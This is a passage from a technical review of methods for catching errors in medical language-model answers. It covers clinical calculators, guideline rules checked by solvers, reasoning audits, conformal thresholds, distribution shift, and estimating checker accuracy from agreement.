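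Interaction lookups could be especially useful because language models have been poor at choosing safe drug combinations. *RxSafeBench* (2025) asked models to select the most appropriate drug in simulated consultations. On the 1,380 cases involving interactions, the best proprietary model, GPT-4, was right only 30% of the time, though current models may do much better.

### Clinical calculators

Doctors often use formulas to turn a patient's measurements into a score or dose. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, for example, estimates how quickly the kidneys clear a substance called creatinine from the blood:

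$$\text{Clearance} = \frac{(140 - \text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}} \times 0.85 \text{ if female}$$

Weight is in kilograms, creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and the result in millilitres per minute. For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.3, the result is 27. Suppose a drug's label says to halve the dose if clearance is below 30. A program that failed to extract the patient's sex and left out the factor of 0.85 would get 32 and approve the full dose.

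Having a program do the arithmetic solves only part of the problem. MedCalc-Bench tests how well language models apply 55 medical calculators to patient notes. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that models often failed the original test even when they knew which calculator to use, because they extracted the wrong values, selected the wrong rule or made arithmetic errors. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) proposes checking these steps separately, since a model can make a mistake and still reach the correct number, and a wrong number doesn't show which step failed.

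A program can catch some extraction errors by testing whether the values are plausible. *LabFactory* (2026) describes 55 executable calculators that convert units and send inconsistent inputs back for extraction. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and the woman's value in that unit would be about 115. If the program treated 115 as milligrams per decilitre, it would calculate her clearance as 0.3, which is low enough to trigger a warning. But this kind of check would miss the omitted factor, because a clearance of 32 is plausible.

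The calculator's code can also be wrong. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's official calculators, including wrong coefficients in kidney and liver scores, missing criteria, and typing errors that set parts of a score to zero. Several of these errors changed the benchmark's answer key. A detector using this code would flag some correct answers and pass some wrong ones, and it would repeat these mistakes for every affected patient.

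### Guidelines as logical conditions

Guidelines often say what to do if certain conditions hold, so researchers have spent decades translating them into logic that a computer can execute. One recommendation from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines for England and Wales, is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have any of seven other symptoms, such as back pain or nausea. As a logical rule, this is

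$$\text{urgent CT} \leftarrow (\text{age} \geq 60) \wedge \text{weight loss} \wedge (\text{at least 1 of 7 symptoms})$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". A program called a solver takes the rules and a patient's facts and works out every recommendation that applies. A detector could then compare these recommendations with the chatbot's answer. If the solver derives "urgent CT" and the answer doesn't mention a scan, the detector has found an omission.

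The first problem is getting the rules right. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 translate NICE's guidance into 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text and found that only about 55% of the lung cancer rules were completely correct. Most mistakes were missing details, such as the word "urgent", and invented content was rare.

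The researchers then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 written patient cases. Of the solver's recommendations, 89% were correct, but it produced only 77% of those it should have. In a detector, the missing recommendations would lead to undetected errors, and the incorrect ones would lead to false alarms.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these mistakes to patient facts that the language model missed or added, but their case-by-case results also suggest a more systematic problem. Recommendation 1.1.5 should have applied to seven patients but applied to none of them, which accounts for seven of the 18 missing recommendations. Occasional missed facts would be unlikely to affect all seven patients. A mismatch between that rule and the way the program recorded facts seems more likely, and someone could probably fix it.

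Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, translated into rules 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug also used for heart and kidney disease. An expert judged 80.1% of 565 rules to be exactly right. More than half of the errors left out a condition. For instance, a rule from a section on type 2 diabetes might not require the patient to have diabetes, so it would apply to everyone.

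Even perfectly translated rules can contradict each other. One rule may recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor to protect the kidneys, while another advises against it for patients with low blood pressure. If a patient needs kidney protection and has low blood pressure, both rules apply, and any answer about the drug will break one of them. Xie and Du used the Z3 solver to search for pairs of rules that give opposite advice and could apply to the same patient. They found 2,442 pairs that conflict only in patients with a particular combination of conditions.

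Their automated method had an F1 score of 0.861 for detecting conflicts, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5 reading the recommendations as text. The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers built the test from rule pairs that their own method had produced and experts had then corrected, so the test was less likely to include conflicts that the method had overlooked.

### Rules compared with a language model

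In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program follows a guideline better than a language model does. In their system, MedDEx, a language model extracts facts from a patient's record, a program follows the guideline's decision tree, and the model writes a treatment plan based on the result.

In one comparison, the program and a language model received identical facts about lung cancer patients, including the stage of the cancer, and each had to select the guideline scenario that applied. The program matched the reference in 79.9% of cases. The language model did best, at 59.5%, with a prompt that included the guideline's own entry rules. With step-by-step reasoning, it matched the reference in 58.3% of cases, although it picked the right broad group of scenarios in 94.2%, as often as the program did.

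The language models in these experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a much larger one might match the program. The references came from clinicians' treatment plans, not from an independent review, so some of the program's apparent errors may be cases where the clinician departed from the guideline.

The program did much worse with poor inputs. It matched the reference in 67.0% of cases when given structured facts extracted by the model, but in only 24.7% when given a free-text summary and a cancer stage predicted by the model. Calculating the stage by fixed rules raised the share of exactly correct stages from 8.1% to 26.9%, which is still very low, presumably because the model often extracted the wrong facts about the tumour.

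MedDEx uses its rules to guide an answer and doesn't check answers from other models. A developer could use the rules to check answers by flagging any plan outside the options the program allows, but the extraction errors would then cause false alarms and let some wrong plans through.

Much of a guideline may also never become a rule. In *MedGuideX* (2026), a language model extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from 841 documents. Of these, 3,796 were usable, and 2,800 became decision trees that passed a check by a language model. About four in ten candidates were dropped, including 827 that had no concrete condition and action. Advice such as "discuss the options with the patient" is hard to express as a rule, but leaving it out of an answer can still be a serious error.

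### When a fact is missing

A patient's question rarely includes every fact that a rule needs. In the system by Gupta and colleagues, the solver treats any fact it can't find as false. If a rule recommends amoxicillin to patients without a penicillin allergy, and nobody has mentioned allergies, the solver will treat the allergy as absent and recommend amoxicillin.

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives each condition one of four values instead of two: confirmed, contradicted, both (if the evidence conflicts) or unknown. An "and" condition is confirmed only if all its parts are. For a 65-year-old with back pain and no information about weight loss, the condition in the CT rule would therefore be "unknown", whereas Gupta and colleagues' solver would treat the rule as not applying.

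This distinction helps only if the system acts on it. In Fan and colleagues' system, VerClin, an unknown exclusion doesn't stop a guideline from matching. The amoxicillin recommendation would still reach the next stage, where language models are used to assess whether it suits the patient. A detector would be safer if it withheld the answer or requested allergy information. Zhu and colleagues' system similarly lists missing patient data in its report.

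VerClin also doesn't check the final answer. It gives GPT-5.2 the matching guidelines and an instruction to include them, but no program tests whether the answer includes them. On a difficult part of HealthBench, VerClin scored 50.4%, compared with 45.7% for a system that only retrieved guideline text. VerClin's guidelines came from HealthBench's own grading criteria, and its rules were refined using failures on the test benchmarks, so these scores show little about how it would do on new questions.

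### Auditing the structure of an explanation

The checks described so far work only where someone has written a medical rule. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general check of whether each step of a model's explanation follows from the patient's case and the earlier steps.

A program first splits the explanation into segments at punctuation marks. A language model then labels how earlier segments, alone or in pairs, relate to each later segment. The labels are "entailment", "contradiction", "neutral" (neither of the two) and "implied", which means the earlier text makes the later segment plausible without establishing it.

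Only "entailment" and "implied" count as support. The program discards "implied" links if the nearest supporting segment is three or more places back, because weak links over long distances often reflect a shared topic. It also removes pairs that add nothing to the support from a single segment.

The last stage is a backward search from each segment towards the case. A segment is grounded if at least one of its supporting sets holds, and a set holds only if every member is grounded. If $g(s)$ means that segment $s$ is grounded, then

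$$g(s) = \bigvee_{P \to s}\ \bigwedge_{t \in P} g(t), \qquad g(\text{case}) = \text{true}$$

Here $\bigvee$ means "or" across the sets $P$ that support $s$, and $\bigwedge$ means "and" across the members of each set.

For example, suppose a woman develops a rash, wheeze and low blood pressure minutes after a wasp sting, and the case doesn't mention her regular medicines. A model's explanation might have these five segments:

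| Segment | Supporting sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She has a rash, wheeze and low blood pressure after a sting. | {case} | Grounded |
| 2. This is anaphylaxis. | {1} | Grounded |
| 3. She takes a beta blocker. | None | Orphan |
| 4. Her blood pressure may fall further. | {3} or {2} | Grounded |
| 5. Adrenaline may work poorly, so have glucagon ready. | {2, 3} | Unsupported |

Segment 3 is an orphan because nothing supports it. For segment 4, the program checks segment 3 first because it is closer, but that route fails. Segment 2 then leads back to the case through segment 1, and one successful route is enough to support segment 4.

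Segment 5 has only one supporting set, which requires both the anaphylaxis (segment 2) and the beta blocker (segment 3). Segment 2 is grounded, but the set fails because segment 3 isn't. Beta blockers can weaken the effect of adrenaline, so the advice would be sensible if the woman took one. The audit flags the advice because the model seems to have invented that part of her history.

### What the audit found in urology cases

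To test the audit, Kohli and colleagues created UroReason from 40 real cases in children's urology. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recommended the next step for each case and explained why. Two physicians labelled the 305 segments, marking 160 as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, meaning vague, incomplete or only partly true. The researchers counted the incorrect and uncertain segments together as 145 problematic segments.

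Four open-weight models each served in two roles. As an LLM judge, the model decided directly whether a segment was correct. In the audit, it only labelled the support between segments, and the program did the rest. Four commercial models served only as judges.

Balanced F1 combines the share of problematic segments flagged with the share of good ones passed. Flagging half the segments at random would give 0.5. The AUROC column is calculated from the two percentages, so each verdict counts only as flagged or passed.

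| Model and method | Problematic segments flagged | Good segments flagged | Balanced F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, judge | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0.340 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, audit | 64.1% | 47.5% | 0.577 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, judge | 10.3% | 2.5% | 0.187 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, audit | 58.6% | 43.7% | 0.574 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4, judge | 22.8% | 1.2% | 0.370 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4, audit | 60.7% | 48.1% | 0.559 | 0.56 |
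| Qwen3-30B, judge | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.079 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B, audit | 51.0% | 40.6% | 0.549 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, judge | 43.4% | 18.1% | 0.568 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge | 40.7% | 10.0% | 0.560 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge | 28.3% | 6.9% | 0.434 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judge | 15.2% | 2.5% | 0.263 | 0.56 |

The open-weight judges accepted nearly all segments and flagged only 4% to 23% of the problematic ones. With the audit, the same models flagged 51% to 64% of the problematic segments but passed only 52% to 59% of the good ones.

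The audit raised balanced F1 mostly by changing how strict the checking was, because that measure heavily penalises a method that passes or flags almost everything. It was hardly better than judging at telling good segments from problematic ones, with an average AUROC across the four models of 0.57, compared with 0.56 for judging.

The best audit scored 0.577 and the best judge 0.568, a difference too small to mean much with 305 segments. A reviewer would also get very different flags from the two methods. The audit with GPT-OSS-120B flagged about 93 problematic segments and 76 good ones, so 55% of its flags were right, compared with 48% if segments were picked at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge found only 59 of the problematic segments, but 79% of its flags were right. About 62% of the segments that the audit passed were good, compared with about 63% for Sonnet.

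The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the judges. They were prompted to flag segments that were inappropriate, unsupported, contradicted or inconsistent, but the prompt didn't list vague or incomplete statements as problems, and these made up nearly half of the problematic group. A judge that flagged every incorrect segment and no others would therefore score only 51% on the first measure.

Many of the audit's false alarms probably come from general medical knowledge. An explanation can include a true statement that neither the case nor an earlier segment supports, and the audit counts it as an orphan. Depending on the model, 38% to 46% of the segments were orphans, while 6% to 10% had some support that failed in the backward search. The search therefore accounted for relatively few of the failures. On olympiad mathematics, where each step usually builds on earlier ones, the two kinds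 of failure were about equally common.

One patient had earlier testicular pain and a varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum). The model concluded that no further imaging was necessary, but the physicians marked this as incorrect because the patient needed a yearly ultrasound. The audit found three pairs of segments that might support the conclusion, but flagged the conclusion because each pair contained at least one ungrounded segment. It also flagged two statements that the physicians had marked as correct, including one that an emergency was unlikely, and passed an explanation of the pain that they had found too vague.

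The audit replaces the judge's verdict with many smaller decisions, but a language model still makes them. Kohli and colleagues used large models because they considered existing entailment classifiers too unreliable for long medical arguments. They plan to train smaller models for the task.

The audit also doesn't compare anything with outside facts, so a false premise can pass if the rest of the reasoning follows from it. In the wasp sting case, a model might write: "This is anaphylaxis. Anaphylaxis requires adrenaline followed by routine hydrocortisone. She should therefore receive hydrocortisone." The third sentence follows from the second. The second counts as grounded if the labelling model labels it as implied by the diagnosis, which a model that learned the old protocol may well do. All three sentences would then pass.

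## Setting thresholds and estimating error rates

Once a detector has scored an answer, the system can show the answer, withhold it or refer the question to a clinician.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose a detector gives a well-calibrated probability $p$ that an answer is wrong. A missed error costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$. Withholding the answer is cheaper on average when $pM > (1-p)F$, which gives the threshold

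$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, the system should withhold answers that are more likely wrong than right. If a missed error is 49 times as bad, the system should withhold any answer with more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

Referring an answer to a physician adds the cost of the physician's time and the chance that the physician also misses the error. The table uses assumed costs of $1,000 for a missed error, $50 for withholding a correct answer and $12.50 for a five-minute review.

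| Chance that the answer is wrong | Show | Refer to a physician who catches every error | Refer to a physician who misses two thirds | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.00 | $12.50 | $19.17 | $49.50 |
| 4% | $40.00 | $12.50 | $39.17 | $48.00 |
| 10% | $100.00 | $12.50 | $79.17 | $45.00 |

If the reviewer is perfect, referral has the lowest expected loss when the chance of error is between 1.25% and 75%. If the reviewer misses two thirds of errors, as physicians did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, that range shrinks to between about 3.8% and 5.2%. Above 5.2%, giving no answer has a lower expected loss.

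Few detectors produce a usable probability of error. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a typical rule, in which a model answers if its entropy is at or below a threshold and otherwise defers to a clinician. But a developer can't tell from an entropy of 0.40 how likely the answer is to be wrong, and so has to count mistakes on labelled answers at several thresholds.

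The right threshold depends on how often the model is wrong and how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. In a radiology test of semantic entropy by Wienholt and colleagues, almost half the answers were wrong. For GPT-4.1, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 caught 90 more wrong answers and raised 37 more false alarms, so the lower threshold is worth using even if a missed error is only half as harmful as a false alarm. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the same change would catch about 14 more errors per 1,000 answers and add about 91 false alarms. A missed error would then have to be more than six times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the lower threshold.

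A single value of $M$ also gives every error the same weight, so a threshold chosen this way can let through a few tenfold overdoses in exchange for catching many harmless errors.

### A threshold from 99 wrong answers

Many hospitals would find it easier to set an error limit than to quantify harm. They might require that the detector miss at most 10% of wrong answers. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps an error rate within such a limit, provided new cases resemble the labelled ones.

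To set the threshold, the detector scores 99 answers that experts have found to be wrong. The tenth lowest error score becomes the threshold, and the system flags every new answer with a score at or above it.

Suppose the model gives one more wrong answer. If it resembles the other 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined order. To pass, it must score below the tenth lowest of the 99, which puts it in one of the bottom ten places. The chance of this is 10 in 100, and ties can only lower it.

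For $n$ wrong answers and a limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor, \qquad P(\text{a new wrong answer passes}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The argument makes no assumption about how the detector works or how its scores are distributed.

The 10% is an average over all the sets of 99 answers the hospital might have collected. For a single set, the true share of wrong answers that pass typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points.

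The limit also doesn't restrict false alarms. A detector that produced random scores would meet it by flagging about 90% of all answers, right or wrong. A conformal threshold can therefore make a detector's sensitivity predictable without improving its ability to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

### When wrong answers have the lowest score

Semantic entropy gives every self-consistent error a score of 0, the lowest possible. If ten or more of the 99 wrong answers are self-consistent, the tenth lowest score is 0, so the threshold is 0 and the system flags every answer. A higher threshold would not help, because it would miss all the self-consistent errors, which make up more than 10% of the wrong answers.

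If only nine of the 99 are self-consistent, the threshold can rise above 0 and the system becomes usable. The limit still holds on average, but most of the wrong answers that pass will be ones the model repeats every time.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem with their model's unanimous answers to licensing questions, which all had the same agreement score. They replaced that score with one based on whether the eight explanations supported one another and how many of the eight answers the model kept when it read documents that might contradict them. The new score had an AUROC of 0.685.

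They also limit the share of shown answers that are wrong. For each candidate threshold, their program counts the errors among the labelled answers that would be shown and calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were above the limit. With a limit of 15%, for example, the probability of 8 or fewer errors in 100 answers would be below 3%. The program picks the threshold that shows the most answers while keeping this probability very low, with a correction for having tried many thresholds.

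With the error rate limited to 15%, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Adding questions from the same exam to the calibration set (the labelled examples used to set the threshold) raised the share answered to 89%. However, only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong, so a system that answered every unanimous question would also have met the limit. A 10% limit is a more meaningful test, and under it the system could answer only 22% of the questions, even with the larger calibration set.

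### Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed conformal factuality, a method that removes the doubtful claims from an answer. Withholding the whole answer because of one doubtful sentence would waste the rest of it.

A language model splits each answer into claims, and a program scores each claim, giving higher scores to those that seem more likely to be true. People label every claim in a set of calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims. With 99 answers and a 10% limit, it sorts the thresholds and uses the 90th lowest. By the same ranking argument, at least 90% of new answers should contain no false claims after filtering.

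Suppose a model's answer on anaphylaxis contains three claims: the correct adrenaline dose (score 0.95), an incorrect recommendation for routine hydrocortisone (0.80) and correct advice to keep the patient flat (0.60). Removing the hydrocortisone claim requires a threshold above 0.80, which also removes the advice on posture. The filtered answer counts as a success because its only remaining claim is true, even though omitting the posture advice is dangerous. An answer with no claims left would also count as a success.

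Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three non-medical sets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels by paid crowd workers. On short biographies, the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 30% to 80% and kept roughly half the claims. Across 1,000 random splits of the questions, the results matched the target on average but had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, because each threshold was based on only 25 questions.

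Their best scoring method counted how often a claim reappeared in five other answers from the same model. A false claim that the model repeated in all five would get the top score. If more than 10% of the calibration answers contained such a claim, the filter could meet a 90% target only by removing every claim.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict factuality targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share of answers without errors fell well below the target. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set raised the share again, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

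### Tests on medical text

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole summary of a medical document and flags sentences that seem unsupported for a clinician to check. It also marks important sentences in the source that the summary seems to leave out. The researchers set a 15% limit on the share of summaries with at least one unflagged unsupported sentence, and another 15% limit on the average share of a document's omissions that the system didn't mark.

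| Source | Summary sentences flagged | Summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence | Source sentences marked | Omissions not marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 13.7% | 12.2% | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Hospital stays | 13.5% | 12.5% | 62.0% | 10.4% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 24.4% | 5.7% | 26.4% | 2.0% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 22.6% | 12.8% | 65.7% | 9.1% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.7% | 6.8% | 72.2% | 7.4% |

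All the results are within the limits. The workload also looks manageable for unsupported sentences, but for omissions in long documents, the system marks about two thirds of the source, so the clinician still has to do most of the reading.

In a small study, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with the system's help. The clinicians or the system found 79.0% of the omissions in the assisted reviews, compared with 50.4% in the unassisted reviews. The assisted reviews took no longer.

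The system relies on LLM judges, though. GPT-5 produced the labels used to set the thresholds, and GPT-5-mini scores each new sentence. Replacing GPT-5-mini with a DeBERTa entailment classifier kept unsupported sentences near the limit, but the system then flagged 40% to 74% of summary sentences. On general text, however, Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or beat language models with a hundredth of the computation. Medical text may be harder for these classifiers, as the MedFabric results also suggest.

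The guarantee applies only to errors as the labels define them. When Bedi and colleagues used two clinicians' own labels for the consultation summaries, the system failed to mark 6.7% of the omissions labeled by one clinician and 21.0% of those labeled by the other. These figures come from 15 documents, so they are imprecise, but the second is above the limit.

Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, found a larger mismatch. Earlier work had used a program called CheXbert to decide whether an X-ray report was acceptable. CheXbert reduces a report to a list of findings and compares it with a reference, counting a missed collapsed lung and an invented minor bone change as one error each. When radiologists rated 970 generated reports against the images, their ratings showed no positive relationship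 with CheXbert's scores. The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original reports used as references. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses a similar automatic labeller that checks 14 conditions.

The researchers used CheXbert to calibrate two methods that produce sets of reports, aiming for 70% of sets to contain at least one acceptable report. By the radiologists' ratings, one method reached 67% to 68% with about five reports per set. The other reached 75% to 76%, but its sets contained nearly all ten available reports, so a radiologist would do better to write the report than to search the set for an acceptable one.

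An error rate can also stay below its limit on average but far exceed it in one subgroup. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had GPT-4.1 extract facts from 1,000 American drug labels. According to another language model, 2.3% of the extracted items were wrong, so a single threshold with a 5% limit accepted nearly all of them. But about a quarter of the items on use in children were wrong. That section contained less than 2% of the items but about a fifth of the errors. With a separate threshold for each section, the program rejected all the items on use in children, 60% of those on drug interactions and 42% of those on contraindications.

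On radiology reports, with a 10% limit on the error rate among accepted items, the program rejected 59% of GPT-4.1's items and 20% of Llama 4 Maverick's, but 12.4% and 13.0% of the accepted items were still wrong. This is probably because Shrestha and Kim chose the threshold at which the error rate in the calibration data just met the limit, with no margin for chance. Their procedure therefore doesn't provide the guarantee they claim.

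*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* reports a similar problem in intensive care. A GPT model used clinical notes to predict whether patients would die early. Its sets of possible outcomes contained the true outcome more than 90% of the time overall, but too rarely for patients who survived.

### When the hospital, the patients or the model changes

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Suppose a hospital had collected its 99 wrong answers in April 2021. None would have been about routine hydrocortisone for anaphylaxis, because that was still standard advice. A month later the guideline changed, and an answer that the model gave every time became wrong. This new kind of error would pass the detector every time, because the model and its scores had not changed.

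Coverage can fall far below its target when the patients change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease from patient data. The sets of possible outcomes contained the true one 97% of the time on patients like those used for calibration, above the 90% target, but coverage was as low as 22% on patients from another source. For some of the models, nearly every set contained a single outcome, so the predictions looked certain but were wrong about three quarters of the time. These weren't language models, but the guarantee for language models also assumes that new cases resemble those used for calibration.

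A change in the mix of cases can break the guarantee even if each case looks familiar. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) broke it just by resampling a test set so that some diagnoses became more common and others rarer. A flu season could similarly change the mix of questions a chatbot receives.

A vendor can also break the guarantee by changing the model. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4, then applied them to answers from smaller models, and the share of error-free answers fell below strict targets. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that the guarantee doesn't hold when an operator changes only a model's temperature or numerical precision. A customer may never learn that these settings changed.

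Software that detects shifts in the data is of limited help. In tests on supply-chain data, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that standard indicators detected a shift in all eight tasks but barely predicted how badly the guarantee would fail. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, which improved results on a general exam benchmark. This could help when the mix of familiar questions changes, but reweighting old examples can't reveal that a guideline has changed.

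### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A developer may also want to know how accurate a set of checkers is without labelling anything. Suppose three checkers each say whether an answer is right, and their mistakes are independent. Two checkers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Rearranging gives

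$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

The left side requires no answer key. With three checkers there are three such equations, which is enough to find three accuracies. If the agreement rates are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the checker that appears in the first two pairs,

$$(2p_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

so $2p_1-1$ is 0.8 and $p_1$ is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 then gives accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make every checker worse than chance, so the method has to assume that most of them are better than that.

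Now suppose all three checkers fail together on a tenth of the cases, perhaps because they learned the same outdated advice, and behave as before on the rest. The best checker's true accuracy falls to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, but the agreement rates rise to 0.766, 0.694 and 0.658 because the three always agree on the shared failures.

| Checker | True accuracy, independent errors | Estimate | True accuracy, with shared failures | Estimate |
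|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Worst | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

All three checkers got worse, but none of the estimates fell, and two rose. The best checker's estimated error rate is about 10%, but its true rate is 19%.

Leniency can cause the same problem. If 10% of answers are wrong and all three checkers pass everything, they agree 100% of the time and the formula gives each an accuracy of 100%. Each checker's actual accuracy is 90%, and it catches no errors.

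Dawid and Skene's method, published in 1979, handles lenient checkers better because it estimates separate error rates for right and wrong answers. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) gives the formulas. The method starts with a guess at the correct labels and uses it to estimate how often each checker makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. It still assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent among answers with the same correct label.

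Later methods use the same pattern of agreement in other ways. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the covariance between each pair of classifiers' verdicts, which factors into one number per classifier, much like the products above. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, add logical rules. For example, an item can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes, so a checker that puts it in both must have made a mistake. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true values on four datasets.

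Epidemiologists have the same problem when no perfect test for a disease exists. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) adapts their solution, which applies two tests to two groups of patients. Two yes/no tests give four possible combinations of results, whose shares add up to 1, so each group provides three independent numbers. For model answers, the six numbers are just enough to estimate six unknowns, which are each test's sensitivity and false alarm rate and the share of wrong answers in each group. None are left over to check the assumption that the tests' errors are independent.

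Researchers now apply these methods to language models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine two models' labels for code comments, but started from 400 human labels. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) used the method to estimate the reliability of individual verdicts from LLM judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accounts for the correlation between one model's repeated verdicts, and needs no human labels if the gap in acceptance rates is wide enough.

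None of this makes the estimates safe to rely on for medical answers, where shared errors are the main worry. Combining a language model with a rule-based checker and a source check is more promising because they fail for different reasons. An outdated guideline could still cause all three to make errors.

### Correcting an error rate with a few labels

Labels make a much more dependable estimate possible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the accuracy reported by an imperfect judge is generally biased. A developer who has measured a checker's sensitivity $s$ and false alarm rate $f$ on labelled answers can correct for this. If the checker flags a share $q$ of new answers, the estimated share of wrong answers is

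$$\frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If a detector with 40% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate flags 13% of answers, the estimated error rate is $(0.13 - 0.10) / (0.40 - 0.10)$, or 10%. This includes errors the detector missed, though it doesn't identify them. A small change in the false alarm rate can shift the estimate substantially. If the false alarm rate were really 11%, the estimate would fall to 6.9%. Measuring a 10% false alarm rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 labelled correct answers.

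*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that when labels are scarce and several judges are available, using the labels to calibrate all the judges usually works better than using them to pick the most accurate ones.

### Which labels people must supply, and when to renew them

| Task | What people label | Smallest workable number | Number used in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let at most 10% of wrong answers pass | Answers, until enough wrong ones turn up | 9 wrong answers | 99 in the example above |
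| Filter claims so that 90% of answers have no false ones | Every claim in each answer | 9 answers | 50 questions per set (Mohri and Hashimoto) |
| Leave at most 15% of omissions unmarked, with 95% confidence | Every sentence of the source and the summary | 19 documents | At least 86 documents (Bedi and colleagues) |
| Estimate accuracy from agreement | Nothing | None | 400 labels in the study of code comments |

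The minimum of 19 documents follows from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, and $0.85^{19}$ is just below 0.05. With only 19 documents, though, a method usually has to flag almost everything.

Finding wrong answers takes the most time. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, experts have to read about 1,980 to find 99, which takes 165 hours at five minutes each. If 1% are wrong, it takes 825 hours. A hospital that wanted separate guarantees for children, pregnant women and patients with kidney disease would need enough wrong answers from each group.

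A language model can supply cheaper labels, as GPT-5 did for Bedi and colleagues, but it may miss the same errors as the detector. When the researchers simulated this, the share of discharge summaries with an unsupported sentence that the detector didn't flag rose to 27%, above the 15% limit. Physicians therefore need to check at least a sample of the labels.

A hospital should renew its labels whenever the vendor changes the model or its settings, a relevant guideline changes, or the system starts serving different patients. Wang et al. and Bedi et al. both call for recalibration on local cases when conditions change.

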